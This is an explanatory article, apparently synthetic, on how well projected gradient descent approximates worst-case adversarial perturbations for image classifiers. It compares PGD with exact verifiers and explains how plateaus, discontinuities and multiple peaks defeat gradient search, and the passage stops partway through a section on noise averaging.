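# Does projected gradient descent find the worst case when the loss is non-convex or discontinuous?

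## The search for the worst case and how PGD performs it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration, a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

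A model is adversarially robust on an input if no change the attacker is allowed to make causes an error. There are usually far too many allowed changes to try one by one, so researchers attack the model and report how often the attack fails. They most often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that increases the model's error. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that PGD can fail either because no harmful input exists or because the search missed it, and the failure alone does not show which.

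Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

### What the attacker maximises

The attacker controls a set of numbers, p, and a procedure, G, turns them into an input. If the attacker may rotate and shift a photograph, p holds an angle and two distances, and G rotates and shifts the photograph. If the attacker may rearrange a 3D scene, p might hold the camera position and the direction of the light, and G is a graphics program that renders the scene. Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter (2023) use this form in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent* for 3D scenes and for adversarial patches, which are rectangles of texture pasted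 onto a picture. For a patch, p holds the texture and its location.

The model f takes the input G(p) and returns a prediction. The loss L compares that prediction with the correct label y and is large when the prediction is bad. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 3.0 when it is 5%. The attacker's problem is then to

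maximise L(f(G(p)), y) over all p in S,

where S is the parameter space, the range of values that p may take. The changes to the input that these values produce make up the perturbation set. An allowed change that gives the model its highest loss is a worst-case adversary. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

In most of the literature, the attacker can change pixels directly. This is the special case where p is the pixel change itself, with one entry per pixel. Here G(p) = x + p for an original picture x, and S contains every p whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. In the panda example, ε was 0.007. The formula is the same as for a rotation, but the search is very different. In a 28-by-28 picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attacker sets 784 numbers that each affect one pixel, whereas a rotation with a shift has only three numbers, each of which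 can alter the whole picture.

An attacker could find the input with the highest cross-entropy loss in S and still miss one that the model gets wrong. With three labels, for example, a model that gives the correct label 40% and the others 30% each is right with a loss of 0.92, while a model that gives the correct label 45% and another label 55% is wrong with a loss of only 0.80. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, therefore recommend losses whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. A common alternative to cross-entropy is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the correct one, which is positive exactly when the model errs.

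### One run of PGD

The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Software computes it by backpropagation, working backwards through f and then through G, so G needs derivatives too. The location of a patch on a pixel grid takes only whole-number values, so G has no derivative with respect to it. Any attack guided by the gradient is a first-order attack.

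Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step. They added ε to every pixel whose gradient entry was positive and subtracted ε from every pixel whose entry was negative. For logistic regression, a linear model, this fast gradient sign method (FGSM) gives the exact worst case, because the direction that raises the loss is the same everywhere. In a deep network that direction changes along the way, so one long step can go badly wrong. PGD takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

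1. Pick a random starting point p₀ in S.
2. Run the model on G(p₀) and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to p.
3. Move every parameter by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result lies outside S, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest point of S.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point, as often as the budget allows, and keep the result with the highest loss.

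When S limits each parameter separately, the update is

pₜ₊₁ = Proj( pₜ + α · sign(∇L(pₜ)) ),

where ∇L(pₜ) is the gradient at the current point, sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, and Proj clips each entry to its allowed range. For other shapes of S, Tramèr and colleagues replace the sign with whichever direction climbs fastest for a step of the permitted length.

If two pixels have original values of 120 and 60 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and ε is 8, the first may range from 112 to 128 and the second from 52 to 68. If the random start puts them at 126 and 57, where the gradient entries are +0.3 and −0.02, a step with α = 4 moves the first up to 130 and the second down to 53. The projection then returns the first to 128 and leaves the second at 53. Both pixels moved 4 units before the projection, although one gradient entry was fifteen times the size of the other. Angles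 are handled in the same way, so a step from 27 to 32 degrees ends at 30 if 30 is the limit.

PGD's result depends on the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, all of which the experimenter chooses. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of ε/4 each, with three restarts, and kept the worst result for each picture. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size as a weakness of standard PGD. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls and then continues from the best point so far. With the same budget and the cross-entropy loss, it outperformed the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks. They also found that the loss under a fixed step size usually stops rising after a few steps, so taking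 many steps is weak evidence of a thorough search.

### Peaks, jumps and flat ground

PGD climbs from its starting point. A local maximum is a point where the loss is at least as high as at every allowed point nearby, and a global maximum is a point where it is at least as high as anywhere in S. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, so it doesn't show whether a local maximum is also global.

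In an invented example, an attacker may rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees either way to fool a classifier with two labels. The loss has a peak of 0.5 at −20 degrees and another of 1.6 at +12 degrees. The model gives the correct label a probability of 61% at the lower peak but only 20% at the higher one, where it misclassifies the picture. A PGD run with short steps that begins at −25 degrees climbs to about −20 and stays there, so the experimenter records a success for the model. A run that begins at +5 degrees climbs to the higher peak and finds the mistake.

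A loss with several separate peaks like this is non-concave, but the literature usually calls it "non-convex" because textbooks usually state optimisation problems as minimisation. A convex function is bowl-shaped, and every local minimum of it is a global one. Maximising L is the same as minimising −L, so the easy case for an attacker is a convex −L, which means a concave, dome-shaped L. "Non-convex" is shorthand for a problem without that guarantee. The "descent" in PGD's name also comes from minimisation, and Venkatesh and colleagues describe the attack as descent on the negative of the loss.

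The gradient can also fail to guide the search when the loss is discontinuous or has plateaus. A discontinuous loss jumps in value at some points, however small the step. A plateau is a region where the loss is flat, so the gradient is zero and the update formula leaves p unchanged.

### Why a weak attack flatters the model

Let an attack return the point q for some test picture. Since q lies in S, the loss at q is at most the maximum over S. If the model errs at G(q), a harmful input certainly exists, because the attack has just produced one. If the model is right at G(q), a harmful input may still exist somewhere else in S. So every picture that the attack breaks is breakable, but some breakable pictures may survive it. Counting survivors over the test set gives

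accuracy under attack ≥ true worst-case accuracy.

This holds for any attack that stays inside S. Missing the worst case can only make the model look more robust than it is, whereas ordinary test accuracy may come out too high or too low by chance. A larger test set shrinks that chance error, but it does not correct for an attack that keeps missing the same kind of harmful input. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) state the same relation in terms of loss. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true average worst-case loss minus the average loss that the attack reaches.

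The gap can be very large. One network had a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%. AutoAttack, an ensemble that Croce and Hein built from Auto-PGD and two other kinds of attack, lowered that to 18.50%. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public ranking of robust models, reports that one of those attacks, a random search called Square Attack, lowered the same network's accuracy to 7.40% when run with 30 restarts instead of one. Smaller gaps persist among recent models. The RobustBench ranking lists a 2024 entry with 72.08% accuracy under AutoAttack and 68.94% under a gradient attack adapted to its design. Each figure is an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack, so the lowest figure for each network is the most informative.

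### Adversarial training and the "universal" adversary

Attacks are also used to train models. Adversarial training fits a network to the harmful inputs that an attack finds, aiming to choose the weights that minimise the average, over the training examples, of the maximum loss over S. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation this takes by using FGSM for the inner maximum, and they mixed the resulting loss equally with the loss on clean pictures. On MNIST, the error rate of their type of network on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random pixel noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or above. The improvement came from searching for harmful inputs, and its size depends on how good that search is. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model trained on an attack that often fails to find adversarial examples will not resist a stronger attack.

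In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017) used PGD for the inner maximum and argued that it is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that a network that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients. They based this on their finding that PGD runs from many random starts on the same picture end at similar loss values, and on their expectation that no other first-order attack would do much better.

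In *mnist challenge* (2017), Madry's group invited the public to attack a network trained this way. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score was the network's accuracy on 10,000 test digits.

| Attack, with full access to the network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
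| Best later submission (August 2021) | 88.00% |

Restarts caused about 290 more digits to be misclassified, a larger effect than "similar loss values" might suggest. A small difference in loss is enough to change the predicted label when an image lies close to the boundary between two labels. The expectation about rival methods held up well, since almost four years of submissions, some of them not based on gradients, lowered accuracy by only another 1.62 percentage points.

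The claim that "no first-order attack does much better" held less well for other people's networks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. The two from Madry's group scored 3.00 and 1.12 percentage points below their reported accuracy, but 13 of the 49 fell short by more than 10 points. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 64.42% when Auto-PGD maximized the cross-entropy loss and 37.29% when it maximized a different loss aimed at nine wrong labels in turn. Both attacks follow gradients, so the claim was false for standard PGD on that network. Carlini and colleagues, including Madry, say that no attack is strongest on every model.

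Even where both parts of the claim hold, they do not show that PGD has found the global maximum. Agreement between restarts shows only that the peaks PGD usually reaches are about equally high. If one random start in 10,000 leads to a much higher peak, 50 restarts will miss it 99.5% of the time. On a plateau, restarts agree only because none of them moves. Agreement between different first-order attacks is also limited evidence, because they all rely on the same local slopes. Those slopes don't reveal a narrow peak on the far side of a flat region or a jump, so all of the attacks can miss it. Madry and colleagues accepted that isolated, higher maxima might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

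Later summaries often drop that qualification. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the 2017 argument as showing PGD "capable of finding the worst-case perturbation". Durgule more carefully claims only that PGD approximates the worst case for first-order attacks. How close the approximation comes is an empirical question. Exact verifiers can measure it for pixel changes on small networks. Rotations and shifts involve only three numbers, so a grid of trial values offers an independent check.

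## PGD checked against exact answers for pixel changes

Small changes to individual pixels are the most favourable setting for PGD, because the projection is simple and the loss of an ordinary image classifier is continuous. Discontinuity therefore can't explain any harmful inputs that PGD misses here. On small networks, researchers can count these misses using an exact verifier, which, given enough time, either finds a harmful input or proves that there is none.

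### How a solver reaches an exact answer

Most exact verifiers work on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network's output is a linear function of the pixels, and linear programming can find the exact worst allowed picture for that combination. Exact verification is hard because there are so many possible combinations.

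Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, hand that choice to a mixed integer solver. This is software that works with linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Each unit gets a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose that the total z entering a unit can only lie between −2 and 3, whatever the attacker does. The unit's output y must then satisfy

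y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ 3a,  y ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

When a = 1, the last condition becomes y ≤ z, which combines with y ≥ z to give y = z. When a = 0, the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 3a give y = 0. The solver receives these conditions for every unit, plus the requirements that each pixel stays within the budget ε and that some wrong label outscores the correct one. If it finds values that meet all the conditions, those values include a harmful picture. If it proves that no such values exist, the network is robust on the original picture at that budget.

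A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on/off settings. The solver can ignore units that stay on, or stay off, for every allowed version of the picture. In one network with 4,804 units, Tjeng and colleagues found that only about 121 per picture were undecided at a budget of 0.1 (pixels run from 0 to 1), which still leaves about 10³⁶ settings. To avoid trying them all, the solver first lets each unit's on/off variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem linear and gives the attacker more freedom than it has in reality. If even this stronger attacker cannot cause an error, the solver can discard all the settings at once. Otherwise it picks a unit, considers "on" and "off" separately, and repeats the test on each half. This procedure is called branch and bound. On that network, the solver did not need to split for over 95% of the pictures.

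### What PGD missed on handwritten digits

The table shows results from Tjeng and colleagues for four MNIST networks. The networks had the same architecture and were trained with the same method, which minimised a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss, but each had its own training budget. The solver settled all 10,000 test digits. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of breakable digits that PGD failed to break, after leaving out digits that the network gets wrong without any attack.

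| Pixel budget | Error with no attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Breakable digits PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.1, PGD overstated the network's accuracy by 27 digits in 10,000, and at 0.4 by 976. PGD missed about one in nine of the breakable digits at 0.1, although few evaluators would worry about a gap of 27, because the gap in accuracy can be small simply when few digits are breakable.

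The training method does not explain the misses. Tjeng and colleagues tested a small network trained on harmful inputs generated by PGD. At a budget of 0.1, its error was 9.03% under PGD, but the exact worst-case error was 9.74%. PGD missed about 12% of the digits that a change within this budget could make the network misclassify.

To learn which digits PGD missed, they computed the smallest harmful change for each breakable digit and ran PGD from a single random start. PGD's success rate was very high when the smallest harmful change was far below the budget, and dropped sharply as that change approached the budget. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the "basin of attraction" of a harmful input, meaning the set of points from which its steps lead to that input. If the budget is 0.3 and a change of 0.05 is harmful, harmful pictures probably fill a good part of the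 allowed region, and many starts lead to one. If no change below 0.29 is harmful, harmful pictures occupy at most a thin layer at the edge of the region.

This would let someone train a network to look robust. The training would make the smallest harmful change fall just inside the budget for as many pictures as possible, say at 0.29 when the advertised budget is 0.3. Accuracy under PGD at 0.3 would then be high, although an attacker with a better search could get many of the pictures misclassified. Tjeng and colleagues described this possibility but did not build such a network.

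The position of the smallest harmful change only partly explains PGD's misses. When the smallest harmful changes were the same size and well inside both budgets, PGD still succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger budgets. The rise in misses down the table may therefore come partly from the training, and not only from the larger region that PGD had to search.

### An "eight" that PGD could not break

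Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe one case in detail. They ran PGD for 200 steps with 10 restarts on the 1,365th image in the MNIST test set, a handwritten eight, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. A mixed integer solver then found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a two.

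They plotted the loss on a flat slice through three pictures: the original, PGD's best attempt and the solver's answer. The harmful pictures lay only in a corner of the slice. A PGD run with a fixed step size tends to overshoot such a corner. The projection brings it back inside, the next step overshoots again, and the run bounces between the edges. Smaller steps would reduce the bouncing. But over a large part of the slice, the gradient also pointed towards PGD's wrong answer and away from the solver's, which smaller steps would not fix.

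Cases like this were rare at that budget. On Gowal and colleagues' best network for it, PGD produced an error of 2.11%, and the verified error was at most 2.23%, a difference of 12 digits in 10,000. At a budget of 0.3, their best network had a PGD error of 6.12% and a verified error of at most 8.05%. The verified figures may be slightly too high, because they include every digit on which the solver ran out of time, whether or not it was breakable.

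### Why more steps may add nothing

Running PGD for longer often fails to find what a shorter run missed. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) show why in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Standard PGD has a fixed step size and no memory, so each step depends only on the current point. If it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps forever.

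Suppose PGD has a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and takes steps of 2, and the loss is highest when one pixel has changed by +3. If PGD has reached +2, the gradient is positive and the next step moves the pixel to +4. The gradient there is negative, so the following step moves it back to +2. Other pixels may be at their limits of +8 or −8, with the gradient pushing them further out and the projection returning them each time. The whole image then alternates between the same two versions, even if PGD runs for another thousand steps.

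Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on 12 networks from the RobustBench ranking, with and without a rule that stopped a run as soon as it repeated a point. On one large ImageNet network, the rule cut the total number of steps from 29.1 million to 2.7 million and left accuracy under attack unchanged at 58.15%. PGD took a median of 3 steps on the images it caused the network to misclassify. On the images where it failed, it began to repeat points after a median of 82 steps, so typically more than 900 of the 1,000 steps could not have changed the outcome.

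Cycles are common but not universal. On two networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, the typical surviving run reached 1,000 steps without repeating, and the stopping rule saved less than 2% of the work. Longer runs on these networks could still have succeeded.

A cycle affects only one run, so restarting may help. When Doldo and colleagues tried this on seven networks, with a total of 500 steps per picture, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. On the Madry group's MNIST network, 50 restarts of 100 steps lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The value of restarts therefore seems to depend heavily on the network and on how many restarts the evaluator can run.

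Another option is to change the step size during the attack, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Croce and Hein found that their adaptive version, Auto-PGD, usually beat PGD with fixed steps. Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without tuning and found it weaker on one CIFAR-100 network, where it reduced accuracy to 56.48% and fixed-step PGD reduced it to 45.02%. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, Auto-PGD was stronger by about 1.2 percentage points. An evaluator with enough time can run both attacks and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

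### Pictures that survived much heavier attacks

Tjeng and colleagues compared the solver with a fairly ordinary PGD attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, examined which pictures survived attacks that used far more computation. For each of eight networks, they attacked 10,000 test pictures with AutoAttack and with two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They then tried to prove the surviving pictures safe with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. For some pictures, the attacks failed but the verifier could not prove safety either.

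They ran BaB-Attack on these pictures. It searches over the on/off settings of the units instead of over pixels. It splits the settings into groups, computes an upper limit on the harm possible in each group, discards the groups that cannot contain a harmful picture, and searches the most promising of the rest first. It also starts from near misses found by PGD and uses a solver to find better settings for only the units on which they differ. The time limit was one hour per picture.

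The table lists their counts. The accuracy figures are calculated from them.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy after PGD and AutoAttack | Pictures neither broken nor proved safe | Broken by BaB-Attack | True worst-case accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 82.18% | 47 | 20 | 81.71% and 81.98% |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 73.62% | 616 | 32 | 67.46% and 73.30% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 48.99% | 151 | 3 | 47.48% and 48.96% |
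| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 52.30% | 265 | 1 | 49.65% and 52.29% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 53.49% | 914 | 6 | 44.35% and 53.43% |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 21.07% | 1,207 | 26 | 9.00% and 20.81% |
| CIFAR-10 G | 2/255 | 50.15% | 0 | not needed | exactly 50.15% |
| CIFAR-10 H | 8/255 | 22.44% | 1 | not run | 22.43% and 22.44% |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 unresolved pictures on networks A to F. This proves that 500 restarts, 1,000 steps and AutoAttack together can still miss harmful inputs, even when the loss has no jumps. It also suggests that they miss few, because they had already broken 13,430 pictures on those six networks and BaB-Attack added less than 1%. But the other 3,112 pictures remain undecided, so the true accuracy on network F could be less than half the accuracy measured with these attacks.

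Zhang and colleagues tried six other ordinary attacks on these pictures, several with extra steps, and none broke many. The best was Square Attack, a random search, which broke 4 of the 47 pictures on network A and 3 of the 616 on network B, compared with 20 and 32 for BaB-Attack.

The results for networks G and H suggest the opposite. Both networks come from Tjeng and colleagues, whose PGD attack left network G with an accuracy of 51.77%. The true figure is 50.15%, so their attack missed about 160 breakable pictures. The heavier attacks of 2022 found all of them, so much of the early gap came from the weakness of the first attack rather than from a limit on what such attacks can find. PGD may not account for all of the improvement, because AutoAttack also includes a random search.

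In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) measured the misses as distances instead of counting them. They used AutoAttack to find the smallest harmful change it could for 40 digits on each of three MNIST networks, 120 cases in all. They then used their own solver to look for a harmful change 2% smaller, and kept shrinking the budget until the solver proved that none was left or 30 minutes had passed. The solver first relaxes the on/off conditions. It then searches for settings that reduce the total violation of those conditions, the "sum of infeasibilities", to zero, which gives a real harmful picture.

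It found a smaller harmful change in 53.3% of the cases, with an average reduction of 26.3% and a maximum of 58%. If AutoAttack's best change for a digit was 0.10, an average improvement would bring it down to about 0.074, and an evaluator who relied on AutoAttack would wrongly call the digit robust at a budget of 0.08. This result is compatible with the counts from BaB-Attack, which look much better for the attack, because a test at one fixed budget goes wrong only for pictures whose smallest harmful change is a little below that budget, while measuring the smallest change tests every picture near its own limit.

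### Planted counterexamples and recent comparisons

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to look robust to PGD despite having a total of 206 harmful inputs planted in them. They wanted to test verifiers, many of which try a quick attack before they start on a proof, so the planted inputs had to be ones that such attacks would miss.

For each chosen picture, they drew a random change that moved every pixel at least a set fraction of the way to its limit, and picked a wrong label for the result. They then trained the network both to give this planted input its wrong label and to resist the harmful inputs that an attack found anywhere else in the budget. These goals conflict, but two adjustments made the training work. They required only a small margin for the wrong label, because a large one made the planted input easier for attacks to find. They also trained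 on the attack's results from several recent rounds, because training on only the newest ones tended to undo earlier repairs. Finally, they ran a stronger attack and discarded every case where it succeeded.

The 206 survivors show that a network can pass a strong attack on pictures that are known to be breakable. They don't measure how often this happens by accident, because Zhou and colleagues built and selected them to have this property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) adopted the benchmark. Every test case in it has a harmful input, so a verifier that reports a proof of safety probably has a bug.

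Recent comparisons on networks without planted inputs are more favourable to PGD. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) combines several verifiers that can prove some pictures safe but leave others undecided. At a budget of 0.1, they left 12% of pictures without a proof. PGD broke 12% on one network and 10% on another, so it missed almost nothing on the first and at most about 2 percentage points on the second. For much larger networks, Doldo and colleagues report that plain PGD came within 1 percentage point of RobustBench's figure on all but one of their ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-100 the difference was up to 7 points. However, RobustBench's figures also come from attacks rather than exact answers.

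### How far exact answers reach

An "exact" answer can be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2023 competition in which one verifier reported proofs for every case in a benchmark, which the organisers later traced to a fault involving an external solver. SoundnessBench has since exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. A harmful input is much easier to trust than a proof of safety, because anyone can run the network on it and check the label.

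Even that check has a limit, because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with hidden faults that appear only at a certain numerical precision, or only when the computer adds numbers in a certain order. A verifier that models one version of the arithmetic may therefore approve a network that fails on another machine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted harmful inputs that were outside the budget by a tiny tolerance. One verifier could prove a network safe while another produced such an input, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the budget has applied with no tolerance. This matters most for harmful inputs right at the edge of the budget, which are also the ones PGD tends to miss.

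Network size is the greater restriction. Wu and colleagues note that deciding whether a ReLU network is safe is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. The number of undecided units matters more than the total. Tjeng and colleagues checked a network with 107,496 units and ran out of time on only 0.31% of the pictures, because the network's training had left fewer than 2% of the units undecided. On MNIST, two of their networks had the same architecture, but the one trained on harmful inputs found by PGD had over four times as many undecided units and took nearly 40 times as long per picture.

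The networks with exact answers are therefore not a fair sample. Many were trained to be easy to verify, which keeps most units fixed within the budget and the loss close to linear there. PGD climbs a nearly linear loss easily, so the small gaps on these networks may understate the gaps on others. The BaB-Attack results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Networks G and H, which were trained this way, had one unresolved picture between them, while the six networks trained on harmful inputs had 3,200.

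Verifiable networks also become less accurate as they get larger. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million units on downscaled ImageNet pictures. It misclassified 90.88% of the pictures under PGD, and the proven upper limit on its error under any allowed pixel change was 93.87%. The gap is only 3 points, but the network misclassified 84.04% of the pictures without any attack. The claim that PGD comes close to the true worst case for a large network with useful accuracy is therefore an extrapolation from smaller or less accurate networks.

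The solver of Tjeng and colleagues also works only when the allowed images form a region with flat sides, or several such regions. A separate limit on each pixel produces such a region. Rotating an image moves its pixel values along a curve, so the same equations do not cover rotation directly.

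## How plateaus, jumps and many peaks mislead a gradient

When the attacker controls a rotation or a camera position, the loss may have many peaks, flat regions and jumps. Each makes PGD fail in a different way, and a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. Papers often group them together, as Venkatesh and colleagues do when they call a landscape "discontinuous, non-convex".

### Three ways for a gradient search to fail

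When the loss has several peaks, even a gradient that is correct everywhere leads PGD only to a nearby one. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction, using a differentiable transformation. When they plotted the loss against angle and sideways shift, they found many separate peaks below the highest one. For pixel changes, Madry's group had found peaks of similar height, so it mattered less which one PGD reached.

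A gradient of zero is also correct on a plateau, because small changes have no effect there. *Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing* (Fischer and Ritschel, 2022) describes software that must turn a coffee mug until its handle points the same way as in a reference picture. While the mug hides the handle, a slight turn doesn't change the picture. The task was to match a picture, but the same plateau would stop an attacker, because any loss computed from an unchanged picture is also unchanged.

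Some of their plateaus would not occur in an attack. In another example, a circle has to move onto a target, and the pixel-by-pixel error stays constant until the two overlap. But moving the circle visibly changes the picture, so a classifier's loss could well change.

At a jump, the gradient describes the slope on one side but not the height of the other. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of throwing a ball at a pivoting bar to transfer as much momentum as possible. Following the gradient increases the transfer until the ball misses altogether. An attacker who keeps the best result so far loses little from this drop. A jump up into a harmful region is a more serious problem, because the slope beside it doesn't indicate the jump, so PGD crosses it only if a step happens to land on the other side.

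### Where jumps come from

Some jumps come from the way software looks up pixels. To rotate or shift a picture, it has to find colours at points between the original pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 200. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies the closer pixel, so the value stays at 100 until the lookup point is halfway across, then jumps to 200. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so PGD never moves. Bilinear interpolation mixes the neighbouring pixels in proportion to their closeness. A point three tenths of the way across gets the value 130, and the derivative is 100 per pixel of shift.

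Engstrom and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, so their loss is continuous in angle and shift. Venkatesh and colleagues cite them for the claim that this landscape is "highly non-convex and discontinuous", but the experiment supports only "highly non-convex". PGD can fail on rotations even when the loss has no jumps.

A patch can move only in whole pixels, but an attacker can compare the loss one pixel to either side and treat the difference as a slope. Venkatesh and colleagues note that this method also tends to get stuck in local optima.

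In 3D scenes, jumps come from changes in which surface is visible. A renderer usually builds objects from triangles and finds which one is in front at each pixel. If it tests a single point per pixel, the pixel changes colour all at once when a moving edge passes that point. Venkatesh and colleagues mention an object that turns and exposes the background. Its edge passes the test points of different pixels at different moments, so the turn tends to produce many small jumps. Averaging the colour over each pixel's whole area removes these jumps, because the pixel then changes colour gradually as the edge crosses it. Averaging does not help when two parallel surfaces swap places in depth, because the whole area where they overlap changes colour at once.

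Physical simulations also introduce jumps. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulators that compute derivatives, describes a particle that bounces off an obstacle with flat faces. A tiny change of aim can make the particle hit a different face and fly off in another direction. The model under attack can have jumps too, as in the k-winners-take-all defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

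### A search along one line

An invented loss with one parameter shows how these obstacles affect different searches. The parameter p runs from −1 to 1, and the classifier has two labels, so it errs wherever the loss exceeds about 0.69. The loss is 0.1 except in two regions. Between −0.8 and 0, it rises in a straight line to a peak of 0.5 at −0.4, then falls in a straight line back to 0.1. From 0.60 to 0.70 inclusive, it is a constant 2.0, and the classifier errs only there.

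A random start has a 40% chance of landing on the hill, from which PGD climbs to −0.4 and stops. It has a 55% chance of landing on the plateau, where PGD does not move, even if it starts at 0.59. The remaining 5% of starts land in the strip and have already found the error, without any help from the gradient. The chance that at least one of k starts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is about 90% for 45 starts. If each run takes 20 steps, the attacker runs the model about 900 times for the same chance that 45 random guesses would give.

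A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 21 points, and two of them, 0.6 and 0.7, are in the strip. A grid with a spacing of 0.25 has nine points and misses the strip. Starting PGD from those nine points does not help, because the loss is flat at 0.50 and 0.75, the grid points on either side of the strip. The evaluator cannot detect the strip from the nine losses, and only outside knowledge, such as a Lipschitz constant, could rule one out.

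Suppose a second hill replaces the strip. The loss rises from 0.1 at p = 0.3 to a peak at p = 0.65 and falls back to 0.1 at p = 0.9, but the model errs only between p = 0.63 and p = 0.67. Both grids have points on this hill, but neither has one in that interval. PGD starting from p = 0.50 with steps of 0.02 reaches p = 0.64 after seven steps and finds the error.

| Search | Flat strip from 0.60 to 0.70 | Hill from 0.3 to 0.9, harmful from 0.63 to 0.67 |
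|---|---|---|
| One random guess | 5% chance | 2% chance |
| One PGD run from a random start | 5% chance | 30% chance |
| Grid, spacing 0.25 | misses | misses |
| Grid, spacing 0.1 | finds it | misses |
| PGD from every point of the 0.25 grid | misses | finds it |

On the hill, ten PGD runs from random starts have a 97% chance of finding the error, compared with 18% for ten random guesses. PGD's success rate depends on the step size. With steps of 0.1, a run from 0.50 ends up alternating between 0.6 and 0.7 and never reaches the harmful part.

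A finer grid, with a spacing of 0.04, would also find the error. It needs 51 runs of the model, fewer than the 99 that PGD needs for ten steps from each of nine starts. But with three parameters, if the hill and its harmful centre are equally wide along each, the fine grid needs 132,651 runs, while PGD from the coarse grid needs about 8,000. Venkatesh and colleagues rely on slopes of this kind when they argue that gradients in a rugged landscape are still "locally meaningful".

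### What averaging over noise recovers

One way to create a slope beside a jump is to average the loss over random changes to p. Let w be noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The averaged loss is

F(p) = E[ L(p + w) ],

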